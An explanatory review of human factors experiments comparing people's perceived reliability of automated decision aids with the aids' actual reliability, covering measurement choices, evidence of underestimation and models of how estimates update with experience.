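# Perceived and actual reliability of automation in trust experiments

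## What is compared when perceived reliability is set against actual reliability?

A decision aid is an automated system that gives a recommendation or an alert but leaves the final decision to a person. Examples include software that flags suspicious luggage at an airport and a language model that proposes an answer the user can accept or reject. These systems make mistakes, and the people who work with them form an estimate of how often. Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, measure that estimate in experiments. They fix the rate at which an aid gives correct advice, let participants work with it for a while, and ask them how reliable it is.

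The practical worry behind these experiments is that people rely on automation too much or too little. Lee and See (2004) describe cases of both in *Trust in automation*, a review whose definitions researchers still use. Pilots failed to take over from an autopilot while it crashed their Airbus A320, and the cruise ship Royal Majesty drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its navigation system malfunctioned. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. Human factors researchers call relying too much misuse and relying too little disuse. Both are easy to count when an aid gives advice on each trial. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, for example, equates misuse with accepting incorrect advice and disuse with rejecting correct advice.

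A wrong belief about how often an automated aid is right could lead people to rely on it too much or too little. Whether it does is an empirical question, and the evidence is hard to interpret without defining terms carefully, because "actual reliability" and "perceived reliability" can each refer to more than one number.

### One trial, and three reliabilities

In an experiment, students might classify vessels on a maritime display. When a vessel lights up, the student uses a set of rules to decide what type it is, such as a cargo ship, and enters an answer. An automated aid then shows its own classification, which the student accepts or rejects. A feedback screen gives the correct answer, so the student learns whether the aid was right. After each trial or block of trials, the student answers a question about the aid's reliability.

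The experimenter uses the first judgement to measure the student's accuracy without help and compare it with the student's self-confidence, which is the student's own estimate of that accuracy. The second decision is used to measure the acceptance rate, the share of the aid's recommendations that the student adopts. Without the feedback, students could judge the aid only by whether it agreed with them, so their estimate of its reliability would partly be an estimate of their own.

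In *Not all information is equal* (Du, Huang and Yang, 2019), university students instead heard the aid before forming any view of their own. In a simulated drone mission, they used a joystick to keep a drifting circle on a crosshair while also reporting whether a person appeared in any of four photographs. At the start of each ten-second trial, an automated detector either announced "Danger" or stayed silent. Checking the photographs took time away from tracking the circle. The students got feedback after every trial.

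In these experiments, actual reliability is the proportion of correct outputs that the experimenter sets. Experienced reliability is the proportion of correct outputs in the trials a participant has seen so far. Perceived reliability is the participant's own estimate of how often the automation is correct. The estimation error is perceived minus actual reliability, in percentage points, and is negative when the participant underestimates.

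The experienced rate can differ from the set rate by chance alone. If a computer draws each outcome at random with probability *p* of being correct, the experienced rate over *n* trials has a standard deviation of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). At a set rate of 80% and 40 trials, that is about 6 points. Roughly 9% of participants will see an aid that is right 70% of the time or less, and about 8% will see one that is right 90% of the time or more. A participant who sees an aid that is right 70% of the time and answers "70%" has counted correctly but is recorded as having an estimation error of −10 points.

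How much this matters depends on the statistic. Across a large group, lucky and unlucky draws cancel, so the average signed error is about the same whether estimates are compared with the set rate or with the rate each participant saw. The difference shows up when the size of each person's error is averaged regardless of direction. In the example, participants who tracked the automation's record perfectly would still miss the set rate by about 5 points on average, some too high and others too low.

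Experimenters can fix the number of errors instead of drawing them at random. Du and colleagues made exactly 37 of their weaker detector's 50 outputs correct. The rate participants experience then matches the intended rate at trial 50, but it can differ before that. If the errors come in random order, the experienced rate halfway through the block still has a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points, and these participants gave ratings every five trials.

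Chance also limits how well anyone can notice that an aid has become less reliable. *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* reanalyses data from 60 people whose aid began at 75% or 90% reliability and then, without warning, either stayed the same or dropped by 5% or 10%. It tracks their reports over windows of 20 to 100 trials. If an aid is right 90% of the time and its errors are randomly placed, the success rate a participant experiences has a standard deviation of nearly 7 percentage points over 20 trials and 3 points over 100. The first 20 trials therefore provide little evidence of a five-point loss, and a participant who overlooks it then has not made a perceptual error.

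Experimenters also tell some participants a reliability figure, which may not match either the actual or the perceived rate. Several recent works on machine-learning aids keep these quantities separate, including *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025). It describes earlier work by Rechkemmer and Yin that separated a model's stated accuracy, the accuracy users observed, and the confidence score attached to each prediction. Stated and observed accuracy substantially influenced trust, while confidence scores had little influence. A confidence score applies to one prediction, whereas reliability here means an average over many.

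### Several true values for one aid

Even when the set rate and the experienced rate agree, "how reliable is the aid?" can have several correct answers, because an alerting aid has four possible outcomes. It can signal a target that is present (a hit), fail to signal one that is present (a miss), signal a target when none is present (a false alarm), or report no target when none is present (a correct rejection).

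Suppose an aid works through 100 trials, 20 of them with a target, and produces 16 hits, 4 misses, 16 false alarms and 64 correct rejections. It is right on 80% of all trials, 50% of its alarms (16 of 32) and 94% of its "no target" messages (64 of 68). A user who puts its reliability at 60% is 20 points too low compared with its accuracy over all trials, but 10 points too high compared with the accuracy of its alarms. The table lists the candidate measures of actual reliability for this aid and for the weaker detector of Du and colleagues (13 hits, 2 misses, 11 false alarms, 24 correct rejections).

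| True value | Calculation | Worked example | Weaker detector | Error of the answer "60%" in the worked example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | (hits + correct rejections) / all trials | 80% | 74% | −20 |
| Alarms that are right (positive predictive value) | hits / (hits + false alarms) | 50% | 54% | +10 |
| "No target" outputs that are right (negative predictive value) | correct rejections / (correct rejections + misses) | 94% | 92% | −34 |
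| Targets that the aid signals (hit rate) | hits / (hits + misses) | 80% | 87% | −20 |
| Target-free trials without an alarm (correct rejection rate) | correct rejections / (correct rejections + false alarms) | 80% | 69% | −20 |

When experimenters report an aid's reliability, they nearly always mean the first row. Users have some reason to think of the second, because they have to respond to alarms and discover the false ones when they check, whereas nothing happens when the aid is correctly silent. Overall accuracy also makes an aid look better than it is when targets are rare. In the worked example, a broken aid that never raised an alarm would also be right on 80 of the 100 trials.

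The values in these rows differ more as targets get rarer. Du and colleagues describe an airport scanner with a hit rate and a correct rejection rate of 95%, used where 1% of bags hold a threat. By Bayes' rule, the chance that an alarm is genuine is 0.95 × 0.01 / (0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99), or about 16%. The scanner classifies 95% of all bags correctly, but most of its alarms are false, so an officer who calls it "mostly wrong" after a week of opening flagged bags is right about the alarms.

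One answer to this problem is to score estimates against several true values. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), a study of lay users working with a skin-cancer classifier, compares their estimates of its accuracy with the system-wide accuracy announced at the start and with four measures computed from the particular images each participant saw: accuracy, precision (the positive predictive value), recall (the hit rate) and F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall). This is informative, but with enough candidate values, one will lie close to nearly any answer, so the comparison means little unless the researcher picks the true value before looking at the data. In the worked example, F1 is 62%, so by that standard the user who answered "60%" is almost perfectly calibrated.

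Experimenters also choose what counts as an error. In the experiments in *Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use* (Short, 2026), participants decided whether to close a school, with six inches of snow as the threshold. A forecast of four inches followed by a fall of six counts as a miss because it leads to the wrong decision, but a forecast of three followed by a fall of five counts as correct, although it is also off by two inches. A participant who counts every deviation as an error will estimate a lower reliability than the experimenter did, even if they remember the forecasts accurately.

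Two aids with the same error rate can also differ in when their errors occur. Sanchez, in *Factors that affect trust and reliance on an automated aid*, criticizes earlier research for looking mostly at the error rate and almost completely ignoring how errors are distributed over time. For example, two aids can each make 8 errors in 40 trials, one with the errors spread evenly and the other with all of them in the last ten trials. Both are 80% reliable overall, but the second was right only twice in its last ten trials.

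### Belief, attitude and behaviour

Participants' perceived reliability, trust and reliance also need to be distinguished. Lee and See use a scheme from the social psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Perceived reliability is a belief about the aid, and it can be true or false. Trust is an attitude, which Lee and See define as the attitude that an agent "will help achieve an individual's goals" in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is behaviour, such as accepting the aid's advice or leaving a task to it.

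One older definition of trust, which Lee and See quote from Rempel and colleagues, ties it to the subjective probability that a person gives to future events, and so comes very close to a reliability estimate. Another, from Mayer and colleagues, defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to someone else's actions, which is an intention. A percentage rating of reliability would nearly measure trust under the first definition, but under Lee and See's it measures one of the things that trust is based on.

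The distinction earns its keep when belief and behaviour part ways. Operators may trust an automated controller and mean to use it, Lee and See point out, and still lack the time to engage it, or find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. The drone experiment has an example in the other direction. Participants followed the weaker detector's alarms without checking the photographs on only 18% to 33% of occasions, although 54% of those alarms were right. Some of them told Du and colleagues that the tracking task was boring and that they preferred looking at the pictures. Their checking reveals something about the joystick as well as about the detector. (Du and colleagues call following an alarm "compliance" and keep "reliance" for trusting a silence; the word has its broader sense here.)

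In a 2024 meta-analysis by Patton and Wickens, cited by Short, higher reliability raised trust, with an effect about twice as large as its effect on dependence. Short concludes that researchers should measure trust and dependence separately. But according to *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026), researchers treat calibrated trust and appropriate reliance as distinct concepts and then measure both in largely the same way, for example by counting how often users follow the system's predictions.

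Lee and See define calibration as the correspondence between a person's trust and the automation's capabilities. Trust above the system's capabilities is overtrust, and trust below them is distrust. They draw good calibration as a diagonal line on a graph of trust against capability. This presupposes that both axes have the same unit, but trust has no natural unit. Goroza, McCarthy-Bui and colleagues (2025) try to supply one in *Quantifying Calibration*, using ratio-scale measures (scales with a true zero and equal steps) of trust, reliance and system capability in a game played with a robot. Perceived reliability avoids the problem because the estimate and the true rate are both percentages, which is a large part of its appeal to researchers. They also use "calibration" for the agreement between perceived and actual reliability.

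### Ways of asking

A participant's estimate of an aid's reliability can be compared with the actual figure only if the question specifies what the percentage is of. "What percentage of the aid's answers have been correct so far?" has an exact answer, the participant's experienced reliability. The question should also explain "so far", because otherwise participants have to decide for themselves which trials to count. Du and colleagues gave such an instruction for trust ratings, telling participants to base them on all the trials they had completed rather than the last five.

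Some experimenters may prefer to ask for the number of errors. This too has an exact answer, but converting it to a percentage also requires the number of trials, which the participant may misremember. Suppose a participant has seen 8 errors in 40 trials and recalls 12. An experimenter who divides 12 by 40 would record a perceived reliability of 70%, an underestimate. But if the participant thinks there were 60 trials, their perceived reliability is 80%, which is correct.

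The correct answer to "What is the probability that the aid's next answer will be correct?" is the aid's current reliability. While reliability stays constant, this is nearly the same as the answer to the first question, but the two can differ widely after a change. If an aid was right on 90% of 40 trials and then on 60% of the next 40, the right answer about the past is 75% and the right answer about the next trial is close to 60%. The answers can also differ when a person has seen only a few trials. Someone who initially treats every reliability rate as equally likely, and then sees the aid succeed five times out of five, should by Bayes' rule put the probability of success on the next trial at 6/7, or 86%. That estimate is rational, although it would look like a 14-point underestimate if compared with the 100% rate the person experienced.

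Agreement with a statement such as "the system is reliable", on a scale from 1 to 7, has no true value to compare it with. No fact about an 80% reliable aid makes 5 the correct response and 4 too low. Such ratings can show only that people think better of one aid than of another. A 100-point scale has the same problem. Du and colleagues had participants mark their trust on a line from "I don't trust the detector at all" to "I absolutely trust the detector" and converted the mark to a number from 0 to 100. Average trust in the 74% detector was between 53 and 59, depending on what the participants knew about it. A participant who marks the middle of that line does not necessarily believe that the detector is right half the time, so these averages do not show that participants underestimated its reliability by 15 to 21 points. The participants also rated the detector's perceived reliability,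 but the researchers left those results out as less relevant to their study.

Answers to the first three questions can each be compared with a different true value, but the fourth question has no true value to compare against. The answer scale somewhat distorts responses even to a well-worded percentage question. Trust questionnaires, which contain many agreement items, have their own uses and weaknesses.

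### Measures of agreement

Once an estimate and a true value are in the same unit, they can be compared in different ways. The signed error shows direction, so its average over people shows whether a group under- or overestimates reliability. But opposite errors cancel. If half the participants answer 20 points too high and half 20 points too low, the mean signed error is zero. The absolute error ignores direction, so the same group's mean absolute error is 20 points. The within-person correlation measures whether a participant's estimates rise and fall with the aid's reliability over time.

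Suppose an aid's reliability is 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% in four successive blocks, and three participants give an estimate after each block.

| Participant | Estimates (%) | Mean signed error | Mean absolute error | Correlation with the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45, 55, 65, 75 | −15 | 15 | 1.0 |
| B | 75, 75, 75, 75 | 0 | 10 | undefined |
| C | 72, 74, 76, 78 | 0 | 8 | 1.0 |

Participant A tracks every change perfectly but underestimates reliability by 15 points each time. Participant B has noticed none of the changes, yet has smaller errors than A on both error measures. C's estimates correlate perfectly with the true rate, as A's do, but rise by only six points when reliability rises by 30. Lee and See call this pattern poor resolution, meaning that a large range of capability maps onto a small range of trust. The slope of the estimates on the true rate would reveal it (1.0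 for A and 0.2 for C), but the correlation cannot, because it ignores both the level and the spread of the estimates. When an aid's reliability never changes, there is no true variation for the estimates to follow.

Some studies therefore report more than one of these measures. *The Influence of Exposure and Error Type on Estimates of Automation Reliability* (2026) evaluates both the sensitivity and the calibration of users' estimates. In *Are Well-calibrated Users Effective Users?*, Merritt, Lee and colleagues (2015) apply sensitivity to trust, defining it as how much a user's trust changes when the aid's actual reliability changes. They warn that a person whose trust changes dramatically may be overreacting, and the same warning applies to reliability estimates.

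Much of the wider literature on calibration uses weaker measures than any of these. *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems* (Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller, 2023) surveyed 96 studies and found that the most common method was to test whether people rated a highly reliable system as more trustworthy than a less reliable one. If they did, the researchers described their trust as calibrated. But people can pass this test while overestimating both systems or underestimating both.

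Other studies in the survey infer trust from behaviour. They calculate how much a person should use the aid, given its reliability and the rewards on offer, and count more use as overtrust and less as undertrust. In an experiment by Jensen and colleagues, participants could check images for dangerous vehicles themselves or delegate them to the aid. In a given condition, delegating 18 images might count as overtrust and delegating 10 as undertrust. Unlike a ranking, this method shows whether trust is too high or too low, and by how much. Its weakness, as Wischnewski and colleagues note, is that behaviour may not reflect trust, since a participant who delegates 18 images may simply want less work.

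## Do people underestimate the reliability of imperfect automation?

Human factors researchers generally think people underestimate the reliability of imperfect automation. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) summarises the literature this way and cites the experiment usually referenced for the claim, *Automated diagnostic aids* (Wiegmann, Rich and Zhang, 2001). The evidence that people's estimates tend to fall below the true rate is better than the evidence on how far below it they fall. People are also better at telling a good aid from a bad one than at estimating the reliability of either accurately.

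### The experiment by Wiegmann, Rich and Zhang

Participants judged whether a reported system failure was genuine, using only an automated aid's diagnosis. The aid was right 60% of the time for one group, 80% for another and 100% for a third. Halfway through the test trials, its reliability rose to 80% for the first group and fell to 80% for the third, while it stayed at 80% for the second. The researchers asked participants how reliable the aid was and how confident they felt. They also recorded how often participants agreed with the aid and how quickly they decided.

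Participants' estimates followed both the differences between the aids and the changes halfway through, so they were paying attention to the aid's record. But Zhang and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that people generally rate imperfect aids below their true reliability. They don't give separate figures for the three groups.

By the end, every participant's aid was right 80% of the time, but the groups had seen different records, so an estimate can be compared with more than one true rate. The table shows how a final answer of "75%" compares with those rates in each group, assuming the two halves of the experiment are equally long.

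| Aid's reliability | Rate over the whole session | Error against the current rate | Error against the whole session |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, then 80% | 70% | −5 | +5 |
| 80% throughout | 80% | −5 | −5 |
| 100%, then 80% | 90% | −5 | −15 |

Only the group whose aid stayed at 80% therefore gives a clean test of underestimation.

Agreement with the aid was related to the estimates but did not match them, which is odd if people simply act on what they believe. If the two possible diagnoses are equally likely beforehand and the aid is right more than half the time, a participant with no other information does best by always agreeing with it. With an 80% reliable aid, this gives 80% correct decisions, whereas agreeing on a random 80% of trials gives 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%. Someone who wrongly believes the aid is 65% reliable should still always agree. Underestimating the aid's reliability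 therefore can't justify disagreeing with it in this task unless the estimate drops below 50%.

Pop and colleagues later used the same three sequences of reliability in a simulated X-ray task. According to Zhang and colleagues, their participants also adjusted their perceived reliability when the aid's performance changed, and those who expected more of automation were more sensitive to the changes. This supports the original finding that people notice differences in reliability, but provides little evidence about whether the estimates were too low overall.

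### How large is the error?

The literature is surprisingly vague about the size of the error, given how familiar the finding is. Zhang and colleagues cite two works for underestimation, the one by Wiegmann and colleagues and another by Chen and colleagues, but give no average estimate from either. They are slightly more specific about an experiment by Barg-Walkow and Rogers with a warehouse aid that was right 75% of the time. Participants who were told this figure still underestimated the aid's reliability, while a group told "90%" came closer to the truth. Exaggerating the figure by 15 points therefore roughly offset the underestimate. The underestimate was not necessarily 15 points, though, because people may give only partial weight to a figure they are told.

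An experimenter can also shift people's estimates of an aid's reliability without changing the reliability itself. *Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines* (2022) compared aids that made human-like errors with aids that did not. Participants rated the human-like aids as 6% more accurate, and the difference remained when the researchers controlled for the aids' actual accuracy. At most one of the two average ratings can be right for equally accurate aids. If participants in another experiment underestimate an aid by a few points, the shortfall may therefore reflect the experimenter's choice of which cases the aid gets wrong as much as how people view automation.

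Even if the estimation error in percentage points were known, its importance would depend on the aid's actual reliability. For example, with an error of −10 points, someone who believes that a 90% reliable aid is 80% reliable thinks it makes twice as many errors as it does, while someone who believes that a 60% reliable aid is 50% reliable overstates its errors by only a quarter.

### Does the error grow as aids get better?

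If underestimation grows with reliability, part of that growth would come from the answer scale, which ends at 100%. An aid that is always right can't be overestimated, so every mistaken answer is an underestimate. The limit has a smaller effect just below 100%. Suppose an aid is 95% reliable, and half the participants would answer 10 points too low and half 10 points too high. The second half can only answer 100%, so the average answer is 92.5%. The group appears to underestimate the aid by 2.5 points, although its errors would balance out without the limit.

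Conditions with low reliability avoid this problem because estimates can be too high as well as too low. If people simply think poorly of machines, they should underestimate an aid that is 60% reliable about as much as one that is 90% reliable. If they instead avoid extreme answers, they should underestimate the 90% aid and judge the 60% aid correctly or even too favourably. An experiment that used only an 80% aid could not distinguish these possibilities.

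How people use aids offers some indirect evidence. Reviewing earlier work, Wickens and Colcombe (2007) report in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* that when an aid is more reliable than the person using it, the two together do better than the person alone, but worse than if the person depended on the aid completely. People also depend less on an aid as its reliability falls. Zhang and colleagues report that an aid below a threshold of about 70–75% reliability may leave people worse off than no aid, and that people often keep relying on flawed automation to save mental effort. People therefore seem to use good aids too little and poor aids too much. They may underestimate the reliability of good aids and overestimate that of poor ones, but a wish to save effort combined with a preference for their own judgement would produce the same pattern.

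*Leaving money on the table* (2025) examined the upper end more directly. Its 127 participants did a signal detection task with and without a diagnostic aid, deciding each time whether a signal was present. The researchers varied the aid's reliability and the task's difficulty between participants, and compared aided performance with that of an optimal strategy. They found that people use aids less efficiently as the aids become more useful.

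A constant underestimate would be enough to produce this result, so it doesn't show that underestimation grows with reliability. An ideal user weighs an aid's advice by the odds that it is right. If the user believes a 90% reliable aid to be 80% reliable, the odds fall from 9 to 1 to 4 to 1, and the user gives the advice less than half the weight they should. If the user believes a 70% reliable aid to be 60% reliable, the odds fall from 7 to 3 to 3 to 2, which is a much smaller loss. The same 10-point error therefore wastes more of the information from a good aid than from a mediocre one.

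Other researchers worry that people trust very reliable systems too much. Rodriguez (2023), in *"Good Enough" Agents*, cites a model in which high reliability strongly predicts over-trust, and says recent studies of people working with AI consistently find the same. In his own experiment with 119 participants, again a signal detection task, lower reliability could help people calibrate their trust because it let them notice several wrong cues.

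Over-trust in Rodriguez's sense shows up in behaviour, so a person can over-trust an aid while underestimating its reliability. For example, someone may believe that a 95% reliable aid is 90% reliable and still stop checking its output because 90% sounds good enough.

People can overestimate the reliability of very reliable aids because they see so few errors. If an aid is right 95% of the time and its errors fall at random, about 36% of participants will see no error in 20 trials. Those who answer "100%" overestimate its reliability by five percentage points. Short experiments with very reliable aids should therefore produce a mixture of small overestimates and larger underestimates, which an average would hide.

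### Do people still rank aids correctly?

People mostly do underestimate the reliability of imperfect automation, but they are sensitive to differences in it. In *Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines*, participants rated the more accurate aids as more accurate, useful, and predictable. Wiegmann and colleagues found the same sensitivity to reliability, as did Pop and colleagues. These results are compatible with underestimation, but they count against the idea that people ignore the evidence and simply dislike machines.

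The clearest exception comes from a 2025 experiment, *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*. The aid's reliability changed from block to block, and participants got immediate feedback on their performance with the aid. Their performance rose and fell with the aid's reliability. Their trust depended on the aid's initial reliability but did not follow the later changes, and it declined in both groups.

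This result is some evidence against the assumption that feedback keeps people's views in line with the facts. It is weaker evidence about reliability estimates, because participants rated their trust, not the aid's reliability. The feedback also concerned their own performance with the aid, so a participant who did better in one block might have credited practice rather than the aid.

Of the experiments in the table, only those by Wiegmann and colleagues and by Barg-Walkow and Rogers provide evidence on whether people's estimates are too low. The others show whether people's ratings change with reliability.

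| Study | Actual reliability | What participants rated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiegmann, Rich and Zhang | 60%, 80% or 100%, then 80% | Reliability | Too low for imperfect aids, but followed differences and changes |
| Barg-Walkow and Rogers | 75% | Reliability | Too low in groups told 60% or 75%, more accurate in the group told 90% |
| Pop and colleagues | 60%, 80% or 100%, then 80% | Reliability | Followed changes |
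| *Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines* | Several levels | Accuracy | Higher for more accurate aids, and for aids with human-like errors |
| *The Influence of Performance Feedback* | Changed between blocks | Trust | Depended on initial reliability, but did not follow changes |

People may be no better at estimating their own accuracy than that of automation. In *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, a 2024 study, participants decided whether two photographs showed the same face, with help from a simulated face recognition system. They estimated the system's accuracy and their own accuracy without help. Their estimates of their own accuracy had a correlation of only 0.18 with their actual accuracy. This suggests that difficulty in estimating accuracy isn't specific to machines, though it doesn't show whether participants rated themselves too high or too low.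 If participants in an experiment rate only the aid, researchers can't distinguish a low opinion of automation from a general difficulty with percentages.

### How far do the findings generalise?

Much of this research uses students and artificial tasks. Zhang and colleagues' experiments are typical, although they examined how efficiently people decide and did not test whether people underestimate aids. In the first experiment, 36 university students aged 18 to 28 judged whether shapes were closer to a circle or an ellipse. Each student completed 1,200 trials over three hours, some with an aid that was right 82% of the time, some with one that was right 50% of the time and some with no aid. The students got feedback after every trial.

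The researchers then excluded four students who were right less than half the time when the better aid gave wrong advice on difficult shapes. They reasonably took this as a sign that the students were not engaging with the task, but the same rule would exclude people who accept nearly everything an aid suggests. In a study of perceived reliability, such a rule might remove some of the people who thought most highly of the aid and so lower the average estimate.

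The people who use automation at work are often much older. In *Understanding Technology Acceptance*, Mayer, Rogers and Fisk (2009) note that the average American farmer was 54 when automation was spreading through commercial farming. Some experiments do recruit older participants. In *Understanding reliance on automation*, Sanchez, Rogers and colleagues (2014) had 60 younger and 60 older adults drive a simulated combine harvester with an imperfect obstacle-detection aid.

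Studies differ on how age affects the use of aids. Mayer and colleagues found that younger and older adults behaved much alike, except that the older ones tended to follow the aid more. They also describe a flight simulation by Johnson in which older adults depended less than younger ones on an aid that was 80% reliable. In an earlier experiment by Sanchez, older adults took longer to adapt to the kind of error their aid made, and adapted less. If their estimates of reliability change just as slowly, older adults would finish an experiment of fixed length closer to their initial expectations than younger adults would. Whether they then underestimated the aid would depend on those expectations.

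The length of an experiment matters for younger people too. Mayer and colleagues found that expectations from a description of the aid persisted through some early successes and failures but apparently disappeared with further use. An estimate given after a few dozen trials may therefore still reflect what people expected beforehand, whereas someone who has worked with a system for years has had far longer to learn how reliable it is. *The Influence of Exposure and Error Type on Estimates of Automation Reliability* addresses this by varying how much experience people have with an aid and how noticeable its errors are.

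Feedback also differs between the laboratory and the workplace. Many experimenters reveal the correct answer after each trial, but a worker may learn that an aid was wrong only much later, or never. In the second phase of *Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines*, participants no longer got feedback on the aid after every question, and they rated the aids as less predictable. Familiarity or fatigue could also have contributed, since this phase always came second. Without feedback, workers notice mainly the errors they can catch themselves, so they could easily overestimate an aid whose mistakes are hard to spot.

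## How do the estimates change with experience?

People who get feedback after every item slowly move their estimates towards an aid's true reliability, but often haven't reached it when the experiment ends. They also react strongly to whatever the aid did last. Most researchers have asked for an estimate only after a block of trials, which hides the effect of a single error. The best evidence therefore comes from three experiments in which students gave a new estimate after every answer from the aid.

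### An estimate after every vessel

Students at the University of Western Australia did the vessel classification task described earlier, choosing from six types of vessel and rating their confidence in each of their own answers. On the feedback screen, they moved a slider between 0 and 100 to answer "what is the probability that the automation's next classification will be correct?", so the right answer was always the aid's current reliability.

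The first experiment below is from *The perception of automation reliability and acceptance of automated advice* (Hutchinson, Strickland and colleagues, 2022). The other two are from the same team's *Human behavioral response to fluctuating automation reliability* (2022). Each student worked in only one condition.

| Experiment | Condition | Reliability in successive phases (number of vessels) |
|---|---|---|
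| 1 | High | 90% (40), 75% (80) |
| 1 | Low | 60% (40), 75% (80) |
| 2 | Start-high | 95%, 55%, 95%, 55% (40 each) |
| 2 | Start-low | 55%, 95%, 55%, 95% (40 each) |
| 2 | Constant | 75% (160) |
| 3 | Large drop | 90% (40), 30% (40), 90% (80) |
| 3 | Medium drop | 90% (40), 50% (40), 90% (80) |
| 3 | Small drop | 90% (40), 70% (40), 90% (80) |

The experimenters did not warn the students that the aid's reliability would change. They told the students about its reliability only in the third experiment, saying at the start that its past performance indicated 90% reliability, which was true until the drop. They set the number of errors the aid made in every block of eight or ten vessels, so chance explains little of the inaccuracy in the students' estimates.

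On average, the estimates rose and fell with the aid's reliability, but they lagged behind it and did not fully converge on it. Hutchinson and colleagues found that students' estimates differed from the true rate from the first phase on. When the aid became reliable again after a phase of low reliability, students who had seen it perform badly rated it lower than they otherwise would have. Their acceptance of its advice did not track these estimates.

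The latest outcome also strongly influenced the next estimate, which psychologists call a recency effect. Within a phase this was a mistake, because an error made another error slightly less likely. Suppose the aid will be right on six of the eight vessels in a block. If it gets the first one right, it will be right on five of the other seven (71%), and if it gets the first one wrong, it will be right on six of them (86%). A student who knew about the blocks should therefore have raised their estimate a little after an error. The students didn't know, so they should have changed their estimates very little, but they changed them a lot.

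Reliability estimates seem to respond to changes in an aid's reliability more readily than trust ratings do. In *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, a 2024 experiment, the aid got better for one group and worse for another, but self-reported trust did not differ significantly between the groups or from block to block.

### Counting and correcting

Strickland and colleagues (2024, *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*) fitted eight models of how students turned a series of outcomes into an estimate. They fitted each model separately to the answers of each of 240 students from the three experiments. Each model takes the series of outcomes that the student saw, coded 1 for a correct recommendation and 0 for a wrong one, and predicts the student's estimate after each outcome.

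The simplest learner counts. It assumes that the aid has one fixed reliability and treats every outcome as equally good evidence about it. In the beta-binomial model, the learner starts with a belief equivalent to having already seen *p* correct answers and *q* wrong ones. After a further *C* correct and *W* wrong answers, the estimate is

(*p* + *C*) / (*p* + *q* + *C* + *W*).

A flat prior, which treats every reliability as equally likely, has *p* = *q* = 1. After 36 correct answers and 4 wrong ones, the estimate is 37/42, or 88%. One more error lowers it to 37/43, or 86%. Each new outcome changes the estimate less as the record grows. The order of the outcomes makes no difference, so the model cannot produce a recency effect. If the aid's reliability is fixed, this method of updating is the best way to estimate it.

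A delta rule does produce one. It keeps no record apart from the current estimate, and after each outcome it moves that estimate by a fixed fraction of the prediction error, which is the gap between what happened and what the learner expected:

*r*ₜ = *r*ₜ₋₁ + α(*c*ₜ − *r*ₜ₋₁).

Here *r*ₜ is the estimate after outcome *t*, *c*ₜ is 1 if the aid was right and 0 if it was wrong, and α is the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.2 and an estimate of 0.80, an error by the aid produces a prediction error of −0.80, so the estimate falls by 0.16 to 0.64. Three correct answers in a row then raise it to 0.71, 0.77 and 0.82. The error lowers the estimate eight times as much as it does for the counter with 40 outcomes, but the estimate recovers within three vessels.

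Applying the rule repeatedly shows what the estimate consists of:

*r*ₜ = (1 − α)ᵗ *r*₀ + α Σ (1 − α)ⁱ *c*ₜ₋ᵢ, summing over *i* from 0 to *t* − 1.

This is a weighted average of the starting estimate *r*₀ and all the outcomes so far, with the weights on outcomes shrinking by the same factor with each step back in time. At a learning rate of 0.2, the latest outcome has a weight of 20%, the one before it has 16%, and the last ten together have 89%.

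Whether it is foolish to give recent outcomes more weight depends on how stable the aid is. Suppose an aid is right on 36 of 40 vessels and its accuracy then drops to 30%, as in the large-drop condition. After ten more vessels, three of them correct, the counter's estimate is 40/52, or 77%. A delta rule that starts the drop at 90% with a learning rate of 0.2 will average 36% by then. Strickland and colleagues give the example of an adversary who attacks a decision aid after a long period of good service. An operator with a strong recency effect would notice quickly, while one who weighed the whole history equally would continue to believe the aid was reliable.

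A delta rule with a fast learning rate overreacts to chance errors, while one with a slow rate adjusts too slowly to a real change. A two-kernel delta rule avoids this trade-off by running a slow and a fast delta rule at once from the same starting estimate. The learner normally reports the slow estimate. When the two estimates differ by more than a threshold, the learner infers that the aid has changed and reports the fast one.

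The table shows how the models' estimates change after two errors and then a correct answer. The counter starts with a flat prior updated on 30 correct and 10 wrong answers, and the delta rules start at 75%. The two-rate rule has learning rates of 0.03 and 0.35 and a threshold of 31 points, the averages that Strickland and colleagues estimated for the students in the high condition.

| | Beta-binomial | Delta rule (α = 0.2) | Slow estimate | Fast estimate | Two-rate answer |
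|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 74% | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Error | 72% | 60% | 73% | 49% | 73% |
| Error | 70% | 48% | 71% | 32% | 32% |
| Correct | 71% | 58% | 71% | 56% | 71% |

The two-rate learner hardly reacts to the first error, panics at the second, and recovers its composure after one correct answer.

### Remembering and detecting changes

In other models, called memory-sampling models, people keep no running estimate and answer the question by recalling past experiences. Strickland and colleagues tried three versions. In one, the student recalls a single outcome, more probably a recent one, with the same declining weights as in the delta rule. The average over many answers looks much like that of a delta rule, but individual answers vary more because each depends on a single memory. In another version, the student recalls either the latest outcome or the average of all outcomes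 so far.

In the remaining version, contingent sampling, the student predicts whether the aid will be right by recalling what followed similar sequences in the past. If the aid has just been right twice in a row, the student recalls what happened after earlier runs of two correct answers. This is a good way to predict an aid whose errors follow a sequence. It could not reproduce the recency effect in the maritime experiments, because a correct answer there was slightly less likely after another correct answer, and students who recalled similar sequences would have learned this.

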